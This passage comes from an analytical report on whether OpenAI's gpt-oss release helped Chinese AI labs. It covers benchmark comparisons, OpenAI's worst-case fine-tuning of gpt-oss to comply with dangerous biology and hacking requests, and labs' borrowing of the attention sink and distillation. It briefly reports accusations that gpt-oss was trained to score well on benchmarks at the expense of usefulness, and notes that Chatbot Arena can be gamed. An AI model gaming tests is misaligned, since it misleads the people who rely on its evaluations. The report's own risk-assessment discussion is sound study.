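The Chinese lead on tests lasted through 2026 and at times became very large. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro as the best open models, with 54 points each, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro with 52. It said the top open model a year earlier was DeepSeek's V3-0324, so China's lead on this index goes back at least to spring 2025, before gpt-oss existed.

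The cleanest comparison comes from July 2026, when the leading American and Chinese open models were announced a day apart. Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling on 15 July, and it became the highest-scoring American open model, with 41 points on the Artificial Analysis index. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 the next day and published its weights on 27 July. It scored 57 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Because the scores appeared so close together, they should reflect the same version of the index, which makes the 16-point gap more meaningful than most.

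Other Chinese models were ahead of Inkling too. *GLM-5.2 is the leading open weights model on the Intelligence Index v4.1*, alecco's repost of an Artificial Analysis announcement, gives Z.ai's GLM-5.2 a score of 51 and MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 44 each. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that Inkling was strong but "not in the same class as Kimi K3". He ranked Kimi's developer, Moonshot, third among all AI labs, behind Anthropic and OpenAI.

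Thinking Machines had used Chinese models to make Inkling. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the final phase of training used data generated by existing open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. An American lab was thus getting the kind of help that American critics had expected Chinese labs to get from gpt-oss.

According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling*, Inkling beat Kimi K2.6 on agentic tasks, in which a model uses software tools to carry out a series of steps, but did badly on factual accuracy. K2.6 was Moonshot's best open model until K3's weights came out, so in the twelve days before that, a Chinese lab might have gained a little by using Inkling as an agent.

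The lead among smaller models changed within weeks. At the end of July, Thinking Machines released Inkling Small, which has 276 billion parameters. It scored 40 in Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026), and The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model* reported that no open model of equal or smaller size scored higher. Since gpt-oss-120b is smaller, it must have scored 40 or less by then.

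On 17 August, Willison (2026) noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that Alibaba had reached 52 with a model a tenth the size of Inkling Small. GLM-5.2's score had risen from 51 to 53 since its launch, so the scoring may have shifted slightly, but not by enough to explain a 12-point lead. A 27-billion-parameter model takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on one H100. Within about a year of gpt-oss's release, China had a much better model for the same hardware.

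In November, Thinking Machines was still the leading American open developer. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the company's Inkling 2 Small a score of 31 and said it would be the highest-scoring open model outside China once Thinking Machines published the weights. This implies that no open model from OpenAI, Nvidia, Google or Meta scored higher, including Meta's Muse Glimmer from August. Moonshot had meanwhile released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) describes as the largest open model in the world. It scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, but Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, so the two scores may not be comparable.

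Amazon unveiled Ergo, an open-weight model for software development and business agents, on 1 December. It has 1.1 trillion parameters, with 55 billion active per token, which makes it larger than Inkling and smaller than Kimi K3. Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026) quotes Amazon's figures for speed and price, which are weak evidence of its ability. Peter DeSantis, a senior Amazon executive, said customers wanted American open models because they were uncertain about security, regulation and continued access to foreign ones. Ergo could therefore sell well even if it trails the Chinese models. Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026) still described open-weight technology as "currently dominated by Chinese companies".

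### How far to trust the rankings

A model can score too high on a test if its training data included the questions, a problem researchers call contamination. Developers train models on enormous amounts of internet text, which may include published tests and their answers, so a model can reproduce a solution without being able to work it out. Contamination can happen by accident, and outsiders can rarely rule it out because companies seldom publish their training data.

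Benchmark contamination could make the parity argument look stronger or weaker than it is. If a Chinese model has memorised the answers, it is a poorer substitute for a Western model than its score suggests, and a Western release would help Chinese labs more than expected. The release would help less if the Western model has memorised them. Some critics of gpt-oss made a related accusation, that OpenAI had trained the model to do well on benchmarks at the expense of ordinary usefulness.

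Developers also report many scores themselves, and they can choose which tests to publish and which settings to use. Meinhardt and colleagues cite the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which found that many leading models performed differently under independent testing than their developers had claimed. They warn that companies can also game Chatbot Arena. Artificial Analysis avoids self-reporting by running the tests itself, but it cannot remove contamination from a public test.

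The tests in Artificial Analysis's index also keep changing, which makes scores hard to compare over time. The company replaces tests that the best models have mastered. Version 4.1.1 combined nine, covering areas such as office work, coding in a terminal, scientific questions and factual recall (Artificial Analysis lists them all). Scores are comparable only within the same version. Kimi K3 scored 57 in July 2026 and Moonshot's newer K3.1 Pro scored 47 in November, but the newer model was probably not ten points worse. The order of models can also change. DeepSeek-R1-0528 was one point ahead of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 and two points behind it in the December figures.

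Results also vary by task. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly summary of Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), puts Kimi K3 six points above K3.1 Pro in the overall ranking for 16–22 November 2026, a gap within the margin of error. In the ranking for building web pages, K3.1 Pro leads by 24 points. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is level with K3 in that ranking, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash is about 20 points behind.

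These problems matter most when two models score close together. R1's one-point lead over gpt-oss in August 2025 is too small to count as evidence, and Qwen's six-point lead is open to some doubt. The problems are unlikely to explain the 16-point gap between Kimi K3 and Inkling, which the same company measured in the same week.

| Measure | Were Chinese open models ahead of American ones? | When |
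|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, models of any size | Yes, narrowly in August 2025 and by a wide margin in July 2026 | Since April 2025 at the latest |
| Coding, on Aider's test | Yes | August 2025, on early scores |
| Tool use, on the retail part of Tau-Bench | No, DeepSeek R1 trailed gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 |
| Artificial Analysis index, models that fit on one 80 GB processor | Not at first | gpt-oss-120b led in August 2025, and Qwen 3.8 27B was ahead of it by August 2026 |
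| Voters' preferences on Chatbot Arena | Yes, though France's Mistral was close | December 2025 |
| Hugging Face downloads (adoption only) | Yes, narrowly | August 2024 to August 2025 |
| New derivative models (adoption only) | Yes | Since January 2025, reaching 63 per cent that September |

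## What did OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss compare, and what did they find?

Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI compared it with leading Chinese open models on biology tests. On most of them, at least one Chinese model came close to gpt-oss. The tests were meant to assess misuse by attackers rather than use by competing labs, so they are only indirect evidence for the parity argument.

In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI concluded that hostile users could not fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach "High" capability in either biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. High is a level in the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. In biology, it means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

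Unlike the question of whether gpt-oss reaches High, the question of whether it advances open models depends on what other companies' models can already do. That second question resembles the parity argument, and OpenAI asked it only about biology.

### A worst-case version of gpt-oss

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI made gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could and tested the result. Developers of other recent open models had estimated the danger by reporting how often the model refused harmful requests. The OpenAI researchers thought this missed the main problem, since people can retrain a model once they have its weights.

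OpenAI produced two versions of gpt-oss and released neither. The biology version complied with dangerous requests and had extra training in biology and in searching the web. The cybersecurity version had extra training on capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises where the contestant breaks into a program to find hidden text.

The researchers compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open models: DeepSeek R1-0528 (the May 2025 update of R1), Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking (a reasoning version of Alibaba's model). They also used o3, a closed OpenAI model, to represent what an attacker might already get from a closed service. OpenAI had previously judged o3 to be below High, so if the worst-case gpt-oss was weaker than o3, it was presumably below High too.

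### Results in biology

The researchers ran four biology tests themselves, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on risks from biotechnology, helped them run four more. These are the results for the worst-case version:

| Test | What it measures | Compared with Chinese open models | Compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | No clear difference from any of the three | Worse |
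| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on things specialists rarely write down | About the same as Kimi K2 | One point better |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Slightly better than R1 | Worse |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Significantly better than all three | Worse |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | Knowledge of pathogens, molecular biology and virology | About 3 to 5 points better than R1 with web browsing | Similar |

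The worst-case gpt-oss was generally the strongest open model, but mostly by small margins. Some of its advantage came from browsing, which the Chinese models did not have in OpenAI's own tests. When OpenAI tested the released gpt-oss without browsing, at least one other open model scored at or near its level on most tests.

TroubleshootingBench is the exception, because even the original gpt-oss, before the extra training, did significantly better on it than the Chinese models. OpenAI created the test for this study by asking scientists with doctorates to write out procedures they had used in the laboratory and describe what would happen if someone did a step wrong. The models had to work out the mistake. They answered only 52 questions, so a lead has to be fairly large to stand out from chance.

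Contamination may be the explanation, since the Chinese models might have been trained on the published procedures in ProtocolQA but could not have been trained on these. But the Tacit Knowledge questions were also unpublished, and Kimi K2 did about as well on them as gpt-oss. Whatever the reason, gpt-oss had a real advantage at one task, and if anyone in China has a use for that ability, the strict form of the parity argument is wrong.

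OpenAI's gpt-oss had its clearest lead in practical troubleshooting, where good human specialists still did better than any of the models. OpenAI gave the same 52 questions to 12 experts and used the 80th-percentile score, 36.4 per cent, as its reference point, which no model reached. The models also did worse than experts on ProtocolQA, but they all beat the 80th-percentile expert on Tacit Knowledge.

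Sources disagree on whether o3 or the worst-case gpt-oss scored higher on Tacit Knowledge, so the comparison is less clear than it looks in the table. OpenAI's model card gives o3 the highest score, while the researchers put the worst-case gpt-oss one point ahead. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's thesis at Tsinghua University (Zhang, 2026), puts o3 1.2 points ahead. The researchers tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, not the released one, which may explain the difference. Their margins of error on some tests were several points wide, so the two models were effectively level. SecureBio's broader assessment, which included long design tasks and attempts by human testers to get harmful help, found gpt-oss less reliable than o3 overall.

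OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1, then added Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when they came out partway through testing. It concluded that these two models had advanced far enough that gpt-oss did not significantly improve on the state of the art. If OpenAI had finished a few weeks earlier, it would have had only R1 to compare with, and SecureBio had generally found the worst-case gpt-oss better than R1. OpenAI might still have reached the same conclusion, because gpt-oss's lead over R1 was a few points, but the evidence would have been weaker.

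### Results in cybersecurity

The extra training did little to improve gpt-oss's cybersecurity skills. On capture-the-flag challenges meant for professionals, the worst-case version scored slightly higher than the original gpt-oss, but the difference was within the margin of error. The worst-case version scored 3 percentage points below o3. The researchers also built five simulated computer networks, where a model had to combine several steps into a complete attack. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of them without hints.

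Browsing and compliance accounted for most of the improvement in biology but made little difference here. The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, and web searches helped the worst-case version make progress only 4 per cent of the time. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools or giving up on a promising approach too early. The researchers were not surprised that training on hacking exercises didn't fix this, because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively to use tools and work through long tasks.

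They also estimated how far persistence could make up for lack of skill. For k attempts at a challenge, they modelled the percentage of challenges solved as

100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

where p is the chance of success on a single attempt and α accounts for the fact that a model tends to repeat its mistakes. If every attempt were independent, α would be 1. Fitting this curve to the scores suggested that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. Someone searching public code for flaws on their own computer could afford that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would risk being noticed.

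In cybersecurity, the researchers used o3 as their only baseline, because even the most capable released models were well below OpenAI's threshold for High capability. We therefore can't tell from these results whether China had a substitute, since a Chinese model might have matched gpt-oss on these challenges or done much worse.

### How fair the biology comparison was

The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as harmful as possible but did not do the same for the Chinese models R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with those three. This strengthens the finding of near parity, because the Chinese models came close to gpt-oss on most tests even without the extra training.

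Other choices may have made gpt-oss look weaker than it could become. The researchers had fairly small sets of training examples, used simple tools, and did not try restoring the hazardous biology material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. OpenAI had also roughly halved some other biology data, though this seems to have had little effect. The closed model o4-mini, whose biology data had not been cut this way, scored about the same as gpt-oss on biology tests after the researchers trained both to comply. A group with more data and better tools might have got more out of gpt-oss, and perhaps out of the Chinese models too.

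SecureBio's external analysis covered R1 but not Qwen3 Thinking or Kimi K2, which came out after it was finished. The claim that those two models were competitive with the worst-case gpt-oss therefore rests on OpenAI's own follow-up tests. OpenAI also acknowledged some uncertainty about the browsing software that R1 used, so the external comparison with R1 is not very precise.

METR (2025), a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method before the release. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve what it published. METR made 17 recommendations, six of which it considered urgent, and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of those six. One recommendation was to recheck the ProtocolQA test, an earlier version of which turned out to have overestimated performance.

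OpenAI only partly met the urgent recommendation to publish clear criteria for High. It told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not reveal them, so outsiders have to take its word that gpt-oss was below High. This matters because o3 had already outperformed the expert baseline on three of four biology evaluations, all except ProtocolQA, so a model at about o3's level was not far from High. The comparison with Chinese models does not depend on that threshold, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

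Despite these limitations, the tests support reasonably well the claim that in August 2025, gpt-oss added little in biology to what an attacker could get from existing open models. It did add something, and *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* says the release might contribute a small amount of new capability. This matches the lenient form of the parity argument, with an attacker in place of a rival lab.

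### The attacker was not DeepSeek

The researchers imagined a technically skilled attacker with good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They assumed this attacker could give gpt-oss substantial further training but could not build an equally good model from scratch.

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot had each just built a model of its own. The weights are therefore worth less to these companies than to the attacker, who can only adjust a finished model. A better training method may be worth much more to the companies than to the attacker, because they have the staff and computers to use it on their next model.

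Money may not be the main difference between the attacker and a company. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 processors. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that is $4.2 million, which the attacker's budget might have covered. But a company also has to pay for the experiments before the final training run, and for people who know how to run them.

Zhang argues that developers often leave the attacker in their tests undefined, and proposes describing each attacker by technical skill, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. OpenAI's researchers specified most of this, which makes it easier to see which attackers their results apply to. METR says it was not asked to consider actors with more resources than the attacker OpenAI had defined, such as a biology start-up that extensively retrains gpt-oss and publishes the new weights for others to build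 on.

### The tests closest to AI research

The Preparedness Framework also covers AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research, which is the category most relevant to whether a release helps a rival lab. OpenAI rates a model High in this category if it helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer working as their assistant would have in 2024. A model could be well below that level and still save a lab some time.

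OpenAI did not make a worst-case version for this category. The researchers said gpt-oss was not close to the High threshold and that further fine-tuning was unlikely to change this much, because its training had already included many software and research tasks. That is a sensible reason to focus on biology and cybersecurity when looking for severe risks, but it leaves the question about rival labs untested.

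The company did test gpt-oss without the extra training. In the model card, OpenAI reports three sets of results:

- On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix problems in real software projects, gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and o4-mini.
- On a set of code changes that OpenAI's own engineers had made, it scored only two percentage points below o4-mini.
- On PaperBench, where models try to reproduce published AI research from scratch, o3 and o4-mini remained ahead.

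The results show that anyone could now download a model nearly as good at some engineering work as o4-mini, whose weights were private. But because these comparisons included only OpenAI models, they don't show whether a Chinese lab could already have got the same help from Qwen3 or Kimi K2.

### What a test of acceleration would have measured

A first step would have been to run the Chinese models on the same three tests, with the same tools and amount of computing. The code changes from OpenAI's engineers would be especially useful, because they come from internal code that Chinese developers are unlikely to have trained on.

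The next step would be to test gpt-oss as a source of training data. Researchers could train identical small models on worked solutions from gpt-oss and from Qwen3, using the same amount of computing for each, and see which small model performed better. A low success rate on single attempts would matter less here than in an attack on a live system, because a lab can generate hundreds of solutions in private and keep the correct ones. The relevant measure would be the number of good examples per hour of computing.

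Neither experiment would measure what engineers learn from the model's design and behaviour. To estimate this, OpenAI could have asked specialists who follow Chinese research which of the disclosed methods were new and how long a lab would probably have taken to find them independently.

To then estimate the time saved, OpenAI could have given comparable teams the same research project, let all of them use the Chinese open models, and given gpt-oss to a random half. It could not have run this trial inside DeepSeek, so it would have needed other researchers as stand-ins, and it would not have known what private models the Chinese labs had. The trial could also have missed gains on other projects. Zhang quotes a similar warning from David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

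Even a rough trial would have produced an estimate that people could debate. For example, if coding takes up 40 per cent of a six-month project, and teams with gpt-oss code 5 per cent faster than teams with only the Chinese models, the project would be shorter by 0.4 × (1 − 1/1.05), or about 1.9 per cent, which is three or four days.

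## Can a lab learn from a released model weaker than its own?

Yes. In their technical reports, Xiaomi and DeepSeek both credit gpt-oss with design details they built into later models, although they could already download stronger Chinese models. The details were small and mostly came from earlier public research, so the reports don't show that gpt-oss saved either company much time. Researchers at Alibaba and the Shanghai AI Laboratory have also used gpt-oss to train small models, even though Alibaba had a better model of its own.

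The clearest case is the attention sink, which is a change to a single formula.

### How an attention sink works

As a language model processes a text, it updates what it has computed for each token by mixing in information from earlier tokens. Attention is the step that sets the proportions. Each layer of the model does this many times in parallel, in units known as attention heads. For each token, a head goes through four steps:

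1. It computes a score, or logit, for every token it can draw on. A higher logit means that the token is more relevant.
2. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which makes all the scores positive.
3. It divides each result by the total of all the results. These fractions are the attention weights.
4. It multiplies the information from each token by that token's weight and adds everything up.

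A token with logit aⱼ therefore gets the weight

exp(aⱼ) / Σ exp(aₖ)

where the sum covers all the tokens the head can draw on. The weights always sum to one, because the third step divides each part by the whole.

This is a problem when none of the tokens is relevant. Suppose a head can draw on two tokens, each with a logit of 0. Since exp(0) = 1, each token gets a weight of 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5, and the head passes on an even mixture of two irrelevant tokens at full strength. Lowering both logits to −10 would give the same result, because the weights depend only on the difference between the logits.

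An attention sink adds a term to the denominator:

exp(aⱼ) / (exp(s) + Σ exp(aₖ))

The model learns a separate value of s for each head during training. If s is 2, then exp(s) is about 7.39, and each of the two tokens gets a weight of 1 / (7.39 + 1 + 1), or about 0.107. These weights sum to 0.213. The other 0.787 goes to no token and adds nothing to the output, so the head is mostly switched off. The sink makes little difference when a token is relevant. If one token's logit rises to 6, its weight is 0.980 with the sink and 0.998 without it.

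Models without a built-in sink tend to develop a substitute for one. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that models such as Llama 2 put a surprisingly large share of their attention on the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens were. The models did this even when the researchers replaced the first four tokens with line breaks. Xiao and colleagues argued that a model has to put its attention weights somewhere, and that the first tokens are convenient because every later token can attend to them.

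This arrangement fails with a sliding window, which saves computation by letting each token draw only on the most recent ones. In a long text, the first tokens soon fall outside the window. Xiao and colleagues measured the effect on Llama 2 13B using perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. Perplexity was 5,158 when the model kept only the recent tokens and 5.40 when it also kept the first four.

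In gpt-oss, every other layer has a sliding window of 128 tokens, and every head has a learned sink. OpenAI explained the sink in one sentence of the model card. It did not look like an important disclosure at the time. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, quoted a commenter, Dimitri von Rutte, who called gpt-oss "probably the most standard MoE transformer that ever was" and mentioned the sink among a few details worth noting. (MoE stands for mixture of experts.)

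### Xiaomi's test

Five months later, the electronics company Xiaomi described the same sink in its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). Xiaomi's model has 309 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active per token. It uses a 128-token attention window in 39 of its 48 layers and full attention in the other nine. Xiaomi writes that its implementation of the sink "follows the design used in gpt-oss".

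Xiaomi wanted short windows because they make long texts much cheaper to process. It says that its design cuts both the attention computation and the memory needed for earlier tokens nearly sixfold. But earlier research had found that very short windows, or windows in too many layers, could make a model noticeably worse. To see whether the sink would prevent this, Xiaomi trained several versions of a 32-billion-parameter model in the same way and compared their scores:

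| Version | MMLU (exam questions) | BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention in every layer | 57.3 | 54.7 | 34.2 |
| 128-token window in most layers, no sink | 54.9 | 52.4 | 36.9 |
| 128-token window in most layers, with sink | 58.3 | 56.1 | 36.9 |

Without the sink, the sliding window lowered the model's score by 2.4 points on MMLU and 2.3 on BBH. Adding the sink more than reversed both losses, though it made no difference on GSM8K. Xiaomi warns that the findings come from its own experimental setup. It trained these versions on 250 billion tokens, about a hundredth of what it used for the finished model, and gives only one score per version on each test, so a gap of one point could be chance. The sink's gains of more than three points are better evidence because they appear on two tests.

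By the time Xiaomi published, Chinese labs could download Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2 Thinking, which both scored higher than gpt-oss on general tests. Xiaomi still took this part of its design from gpt-oss.

Xiaomi's gain from the sink was smaller than the sixfold saving, however, because most of that saving comes from the sliding window, an older technique. Without the sink, Xiaomi could probably have chosen a longer window or kept full attention in more layers, and still saved a lot of computation. Its gain from the sink is the difference between that design and the one it used.

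### What DeepSeek took

The DeepSeek-V4 technical report (DeepSeek, 2026) cites the gpt-oss model card in connection with three techniques. The larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters, over ten times as many as gpt-oss-120b. DeepSeek's R1 was already about level with gpt-oss in August 2025, so DeepSeek had little use for gpt-oss as a finished product.

| Technique | What OpenAI disclosed in the card | Earlier public work | What DeepSeek did |
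|---|---|---|---|
| Attention sink | A learned term in the denominator for each head | Papers on attention sinks from 2023 and 2024 | Gave each head a learned sink |
| SwiGLU clamping | A footnote mentioning it, without the limits | Papers from 2017 and 2024 on clamping in general | Set its own limits and used them throughout training |
| 4-bit expert weights | The number format and the share of the model it covers | A 2023 paper on the format | Used the format for the expert weights and part of the attention calculation |

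SwiGLU is a calculation inside each layer that multiplies two sets of numbers, one of which acts as a gate on the other. The results are occasionally very large, and these outliers can destabilise training. Clamping replaces any value beyond a fixed limit with the limit itself. DeepSeek capped the gate at 10 and kept the other set between −10 and 10. It reports that this removed the outliers and substantially helped stabilise training without hurting performance, although it doesn't fully understand why.

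This may have been more valuable to DeepSeek than the sink, because instability in a training run on 33 trillion tokens can waste a lot of computing. But DeepSeek also had its own remedy, called Anticipatory Routing. When training error suddenly jumped, its system returned to a slightly earlier point in training and temporarily used slightly older parameters to decide which experts should process each token. DeepSeek used both methods and does not say how training would have gone with only one.

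The third technique, storing the experts' parameters in about four bits each, is weaker evidence of borrowing. In gpt-oss, the experts (the parts the model uses selectively) hold over 90 per cent of the parameters, so this greatly reduces the memory the model needs. DeepSeek cites OpenAI only for observing that expert weights take up a lot of memory. It credits the format, a public standard called MXFP4, to Rouhani and colleagues' 2023 paper. DeepSeek also worked out how to convert the 4-bit numbers to 8-bit ones without losing information, which let it keep using its existing training software.

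### Why a published idea can still be news

OpenAI did not invent the attention sink either. Its model card compares its version to two earlier ideas, "off-by-one attention and attention sinks", both of which Xiao and colleagues discussed in 2023.

Off-by-one attention adds 1 to the denominator, which is the same as fixing s at 0, since exp(0) = 1. In the example above, each token would get a weight of a third. Xiao and colleagues compared this method with a learned sink, an extra token placed at the start of every training text. They trained three models with 160 million parameters each and measured perplexity when the models kept only one initial token along with the recent ones. The learned sink scored 18.01, ordinary attention 18.49 and off-by-one attention 19.90. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reported that sinks appear even in small models, and traced them partly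 to the requirement that the weights sum to one. It found that without this requirement, sinks did not emerge in models of up to a billion parameters.

Chinese engineers could therefore have read about the idea almost two years before gpt-oss. But they could not learn from these experiments whether it worked in a large commercial model, because gpt-oss-120b is about 700 times the size of the models that Xiao and colleagues trained. Researchers publish far more ideas than any lab can test at full scale, and many that help a small model do nothing for a big one. OpenAI's use of the sink gave other labs evidence that it was worth trying. This seems to have mattered to Xiaomi, whose report credits OpenAI with showing that a learned sink substantially improves models with sliding windows.

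So even if Patel is right that OpenAI used only publicly known components, other labs may still have learned something. In the formula for a lab's gain, M has to include both methods that are new to the lab and evidence that a known method works.

### Did the weights matter, or only the description?

Neither Xiaomi nor DeepSeek describes doing anything with the sink that required the gpt-oss weights. An engineer could have implemented it from the sentence in the model card. With the weights, the companies could also have looked up the values of s that OpenAI's model had learned, or removed the sinks to see what went wrong, but neither reports doing so.

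A paper released without a model can spread methods just as well. DeepSeek replaced a major stage of V4's training with on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and learns from the probability that stronger or more specialised models would have given each word. One of DeepSeek's two main references for this method is an October 2025 post by Thinking Machines Lab, which had not yet released a model of its own. The post may have helped DeepSeek more than the sink did, and a restriction on releasing weights would not have covered it.

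In practice, the description and the weights are harder to separate, because running a model requires software that performs exactly the same calculations. That software reveals design choices the developer might not otherwise have published. For example, OpenAI mentioned SwiGLU clamping only in a footnote and did not give the limits, but any working copy of gpt-oss has to apply them. OpenAI could have published the same details about a closed model, but it had kept the methods behind its strongest models private. So although Chinese labs did not need the weights to copy the sink, they might never have seen the description if OpenAI had not released the model.

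### How much time did it save?

The citations show that Xiaomi and DeepSeek knew about gpt-oss and thought it deserved credit, but they don't show when the labs would have adopted the same techniques without it. Researchers may cite a paper just to acknowledge who did something first or to point readers to a fuller explanation. DeepSeek cites both OpenAI and Xiao and colleagues for the attention sink, and its engineers may have learned of it from either. A lab can also copy a method without citing anyone, so a missing citation wouldn't prove that it gained nothing.

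Testing the sink would not have taken Xiaomi long. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so one version of the 32-billion-parameter model needed about

6 × 32 billion × 250 billion = 4.8 × 10²² operations.

If an H100 processor performs 400 trillion operations per second, that is about 33,000 processor-hours, or a day and a half on 1,000 processors. This leaves out the later stages of training and writing the code, but the whole experiment probably took only weeks.

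The larger uncertainty is how long Xiaomi would have taken to think of trying it. The company already knew that short windows could hurt performance, and research on sinks was an obvious place to look for a solution. If an engineer would have found it within a month, gpt-oss saved at most about a month on this part of the design. If the team was waiting for training data or processors anyway, gpt-oss may have made the model slightly better without making it ready any sooner.

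DeepSeek estimates that V4 trails the best closed models by about three to six months in reasoning, so saving a month would matter to a lab in its position. But neither report contains evidence of a time saving that large. Xiaomi's report makes it hard to defend the strict form of the parity argument, which allows no gain at all, because Xiaomi would have had to reach the same design just as soon without gpt-oss. Both reports are consistent with a small gain, which the lenient form allows.

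### Would Chinese labs train on its outputs?

Critics of gpt-oss worried most about distillation. Mowshowitz, who called the release a huge mistake, wrote a few days afterwards that it was unclear what the models were for "other than distillation into Chinese models". Anyone could see their full reasoning, and he thought they were better for their size than earlier open models, so he expected high-quality training data to become much cheaper to produce. He predicted that Chinese companies would rush to distil gpt-oss and reverse-engineer OpenAI's methods, leading to an explosion of new models within months and narrowing the gap with the United States.

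He also considered the objection that nobody would bother with gpt-oss if it wasn't good enough. He answered that it might be too uneven for everyday products and still be very good at the few things other labs wanted to copy.

In a forum discussion of the post, one reader replied that Chinese labs already routinely distilled their own larger models and had well-developed systems for doing so. The reader added that gpt-oss's ability to generate data faster would be no advantage if the labs didn't want the data.

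Labs commonly train one model on another's outputs, which is called distillation. When DeepSeek released R1, it also fine-tuned several small open models on R1's reasoning, and many other groups copied the approach. Alibaba used another form of distillation for Qwen3. gpt-oss was not the first strong model whose reasoning outsiders could collect. *Learning to Reason* (2025) notes that OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 kept their reasoning hidden, while both DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss exposed it. Some Chinese researchers were still interested in using gpt-oss as a teacher model.

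### Alibaba's small model

In January 2026, a team at Alibaba Cloud used gpt-oss-120b to train a model with 4 billion parameters, although Alibaba had the stronger Qwen3-235B. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, started from a small Qwen3 model and trained it in three stages:

1. They had gpt-oss write solutions with little randomness, so that the small model could first learn its most typical patterns.
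2. They increased the randomness to expose the small model to a wider range of solutions.
3. They let the small model begin its own solutions, cut them off at random points and had gpt-oss finish them. This gave the small model practice in continuing from its own writing, which it has to do when people use it.

In the first two stages, they favoured solutions that gpt-oss was confident about but the small model would have been unlikely to write.

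The resulting model scored 83.3 on the 2025 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 92.5 for gpt-oss-120b in OpenAI's tests without tools. It also beat some models with 32 billion parameters. The team used 448,000 training examples, roughly a tenth as many as most similar open projects. They also published the examples, so other labs can now train on gpt-oss's reasoning without running the model.

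Yan and colleagues say the pairing demonstrates that their method works across model families. That gave them a reason to use another company's model, so the pairing does not show that gpt-oss was a better teacher than Qwen3-235B. Price was probably a minor consideration. If each example had 20,000 tokens and an H100 managed 100 trillion operations per second, generating the examples would take about 250 processor-hours with gpt-oss and 1,100 with Qwen3-235B. At $2 an hour, the difference is about $1,700. For a lab generating a thousand times as much data, it would be about $1.7 million, and price would matter more.

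### When copying made the student worse

*How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that distillation from gpt-oss could make a model worse. The researchers, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Dalian University of Technology and Nanjing University, tried to improve Qwen3-8B at programming by training it on gpt-oss-120b's answers to 80,000 questions. Qwen3-8B's scores fell on all four programming tests.

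The researchers blamed a difference in style between gpt-oss and Qwen3-8B. A model's reasoning contains the steps of a solution, but also connecting phrases such as "Okay, let's see", and the two models use different phrases. Training on gpt-oss's text disrupted the way of reasoning that Qwen3-8B had already learned.

They solved this by having the two models write each answer together. Qwen3-8B wrote the connecting phrases and gpt-oss wrote the steps of the solution, taking turns in passages of up to 20 tokens. After each turn, a third, small model cut off any text that the other model should have written. Qwen3-8B wrote the final answer, but about 78 per cent of the text came from gpt-oss.

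| Training data for Qwen3-8B | LiveCodeBench-V6 | LiveCodeBench-Pro | OJBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 49.58 | 25.35 | 18.75 |
| Written by gpt-oss-120b alone | 36.57 | 22.10 | 8.73 |
| Written by both models | 55.43 | 36.69 | 25.43 |

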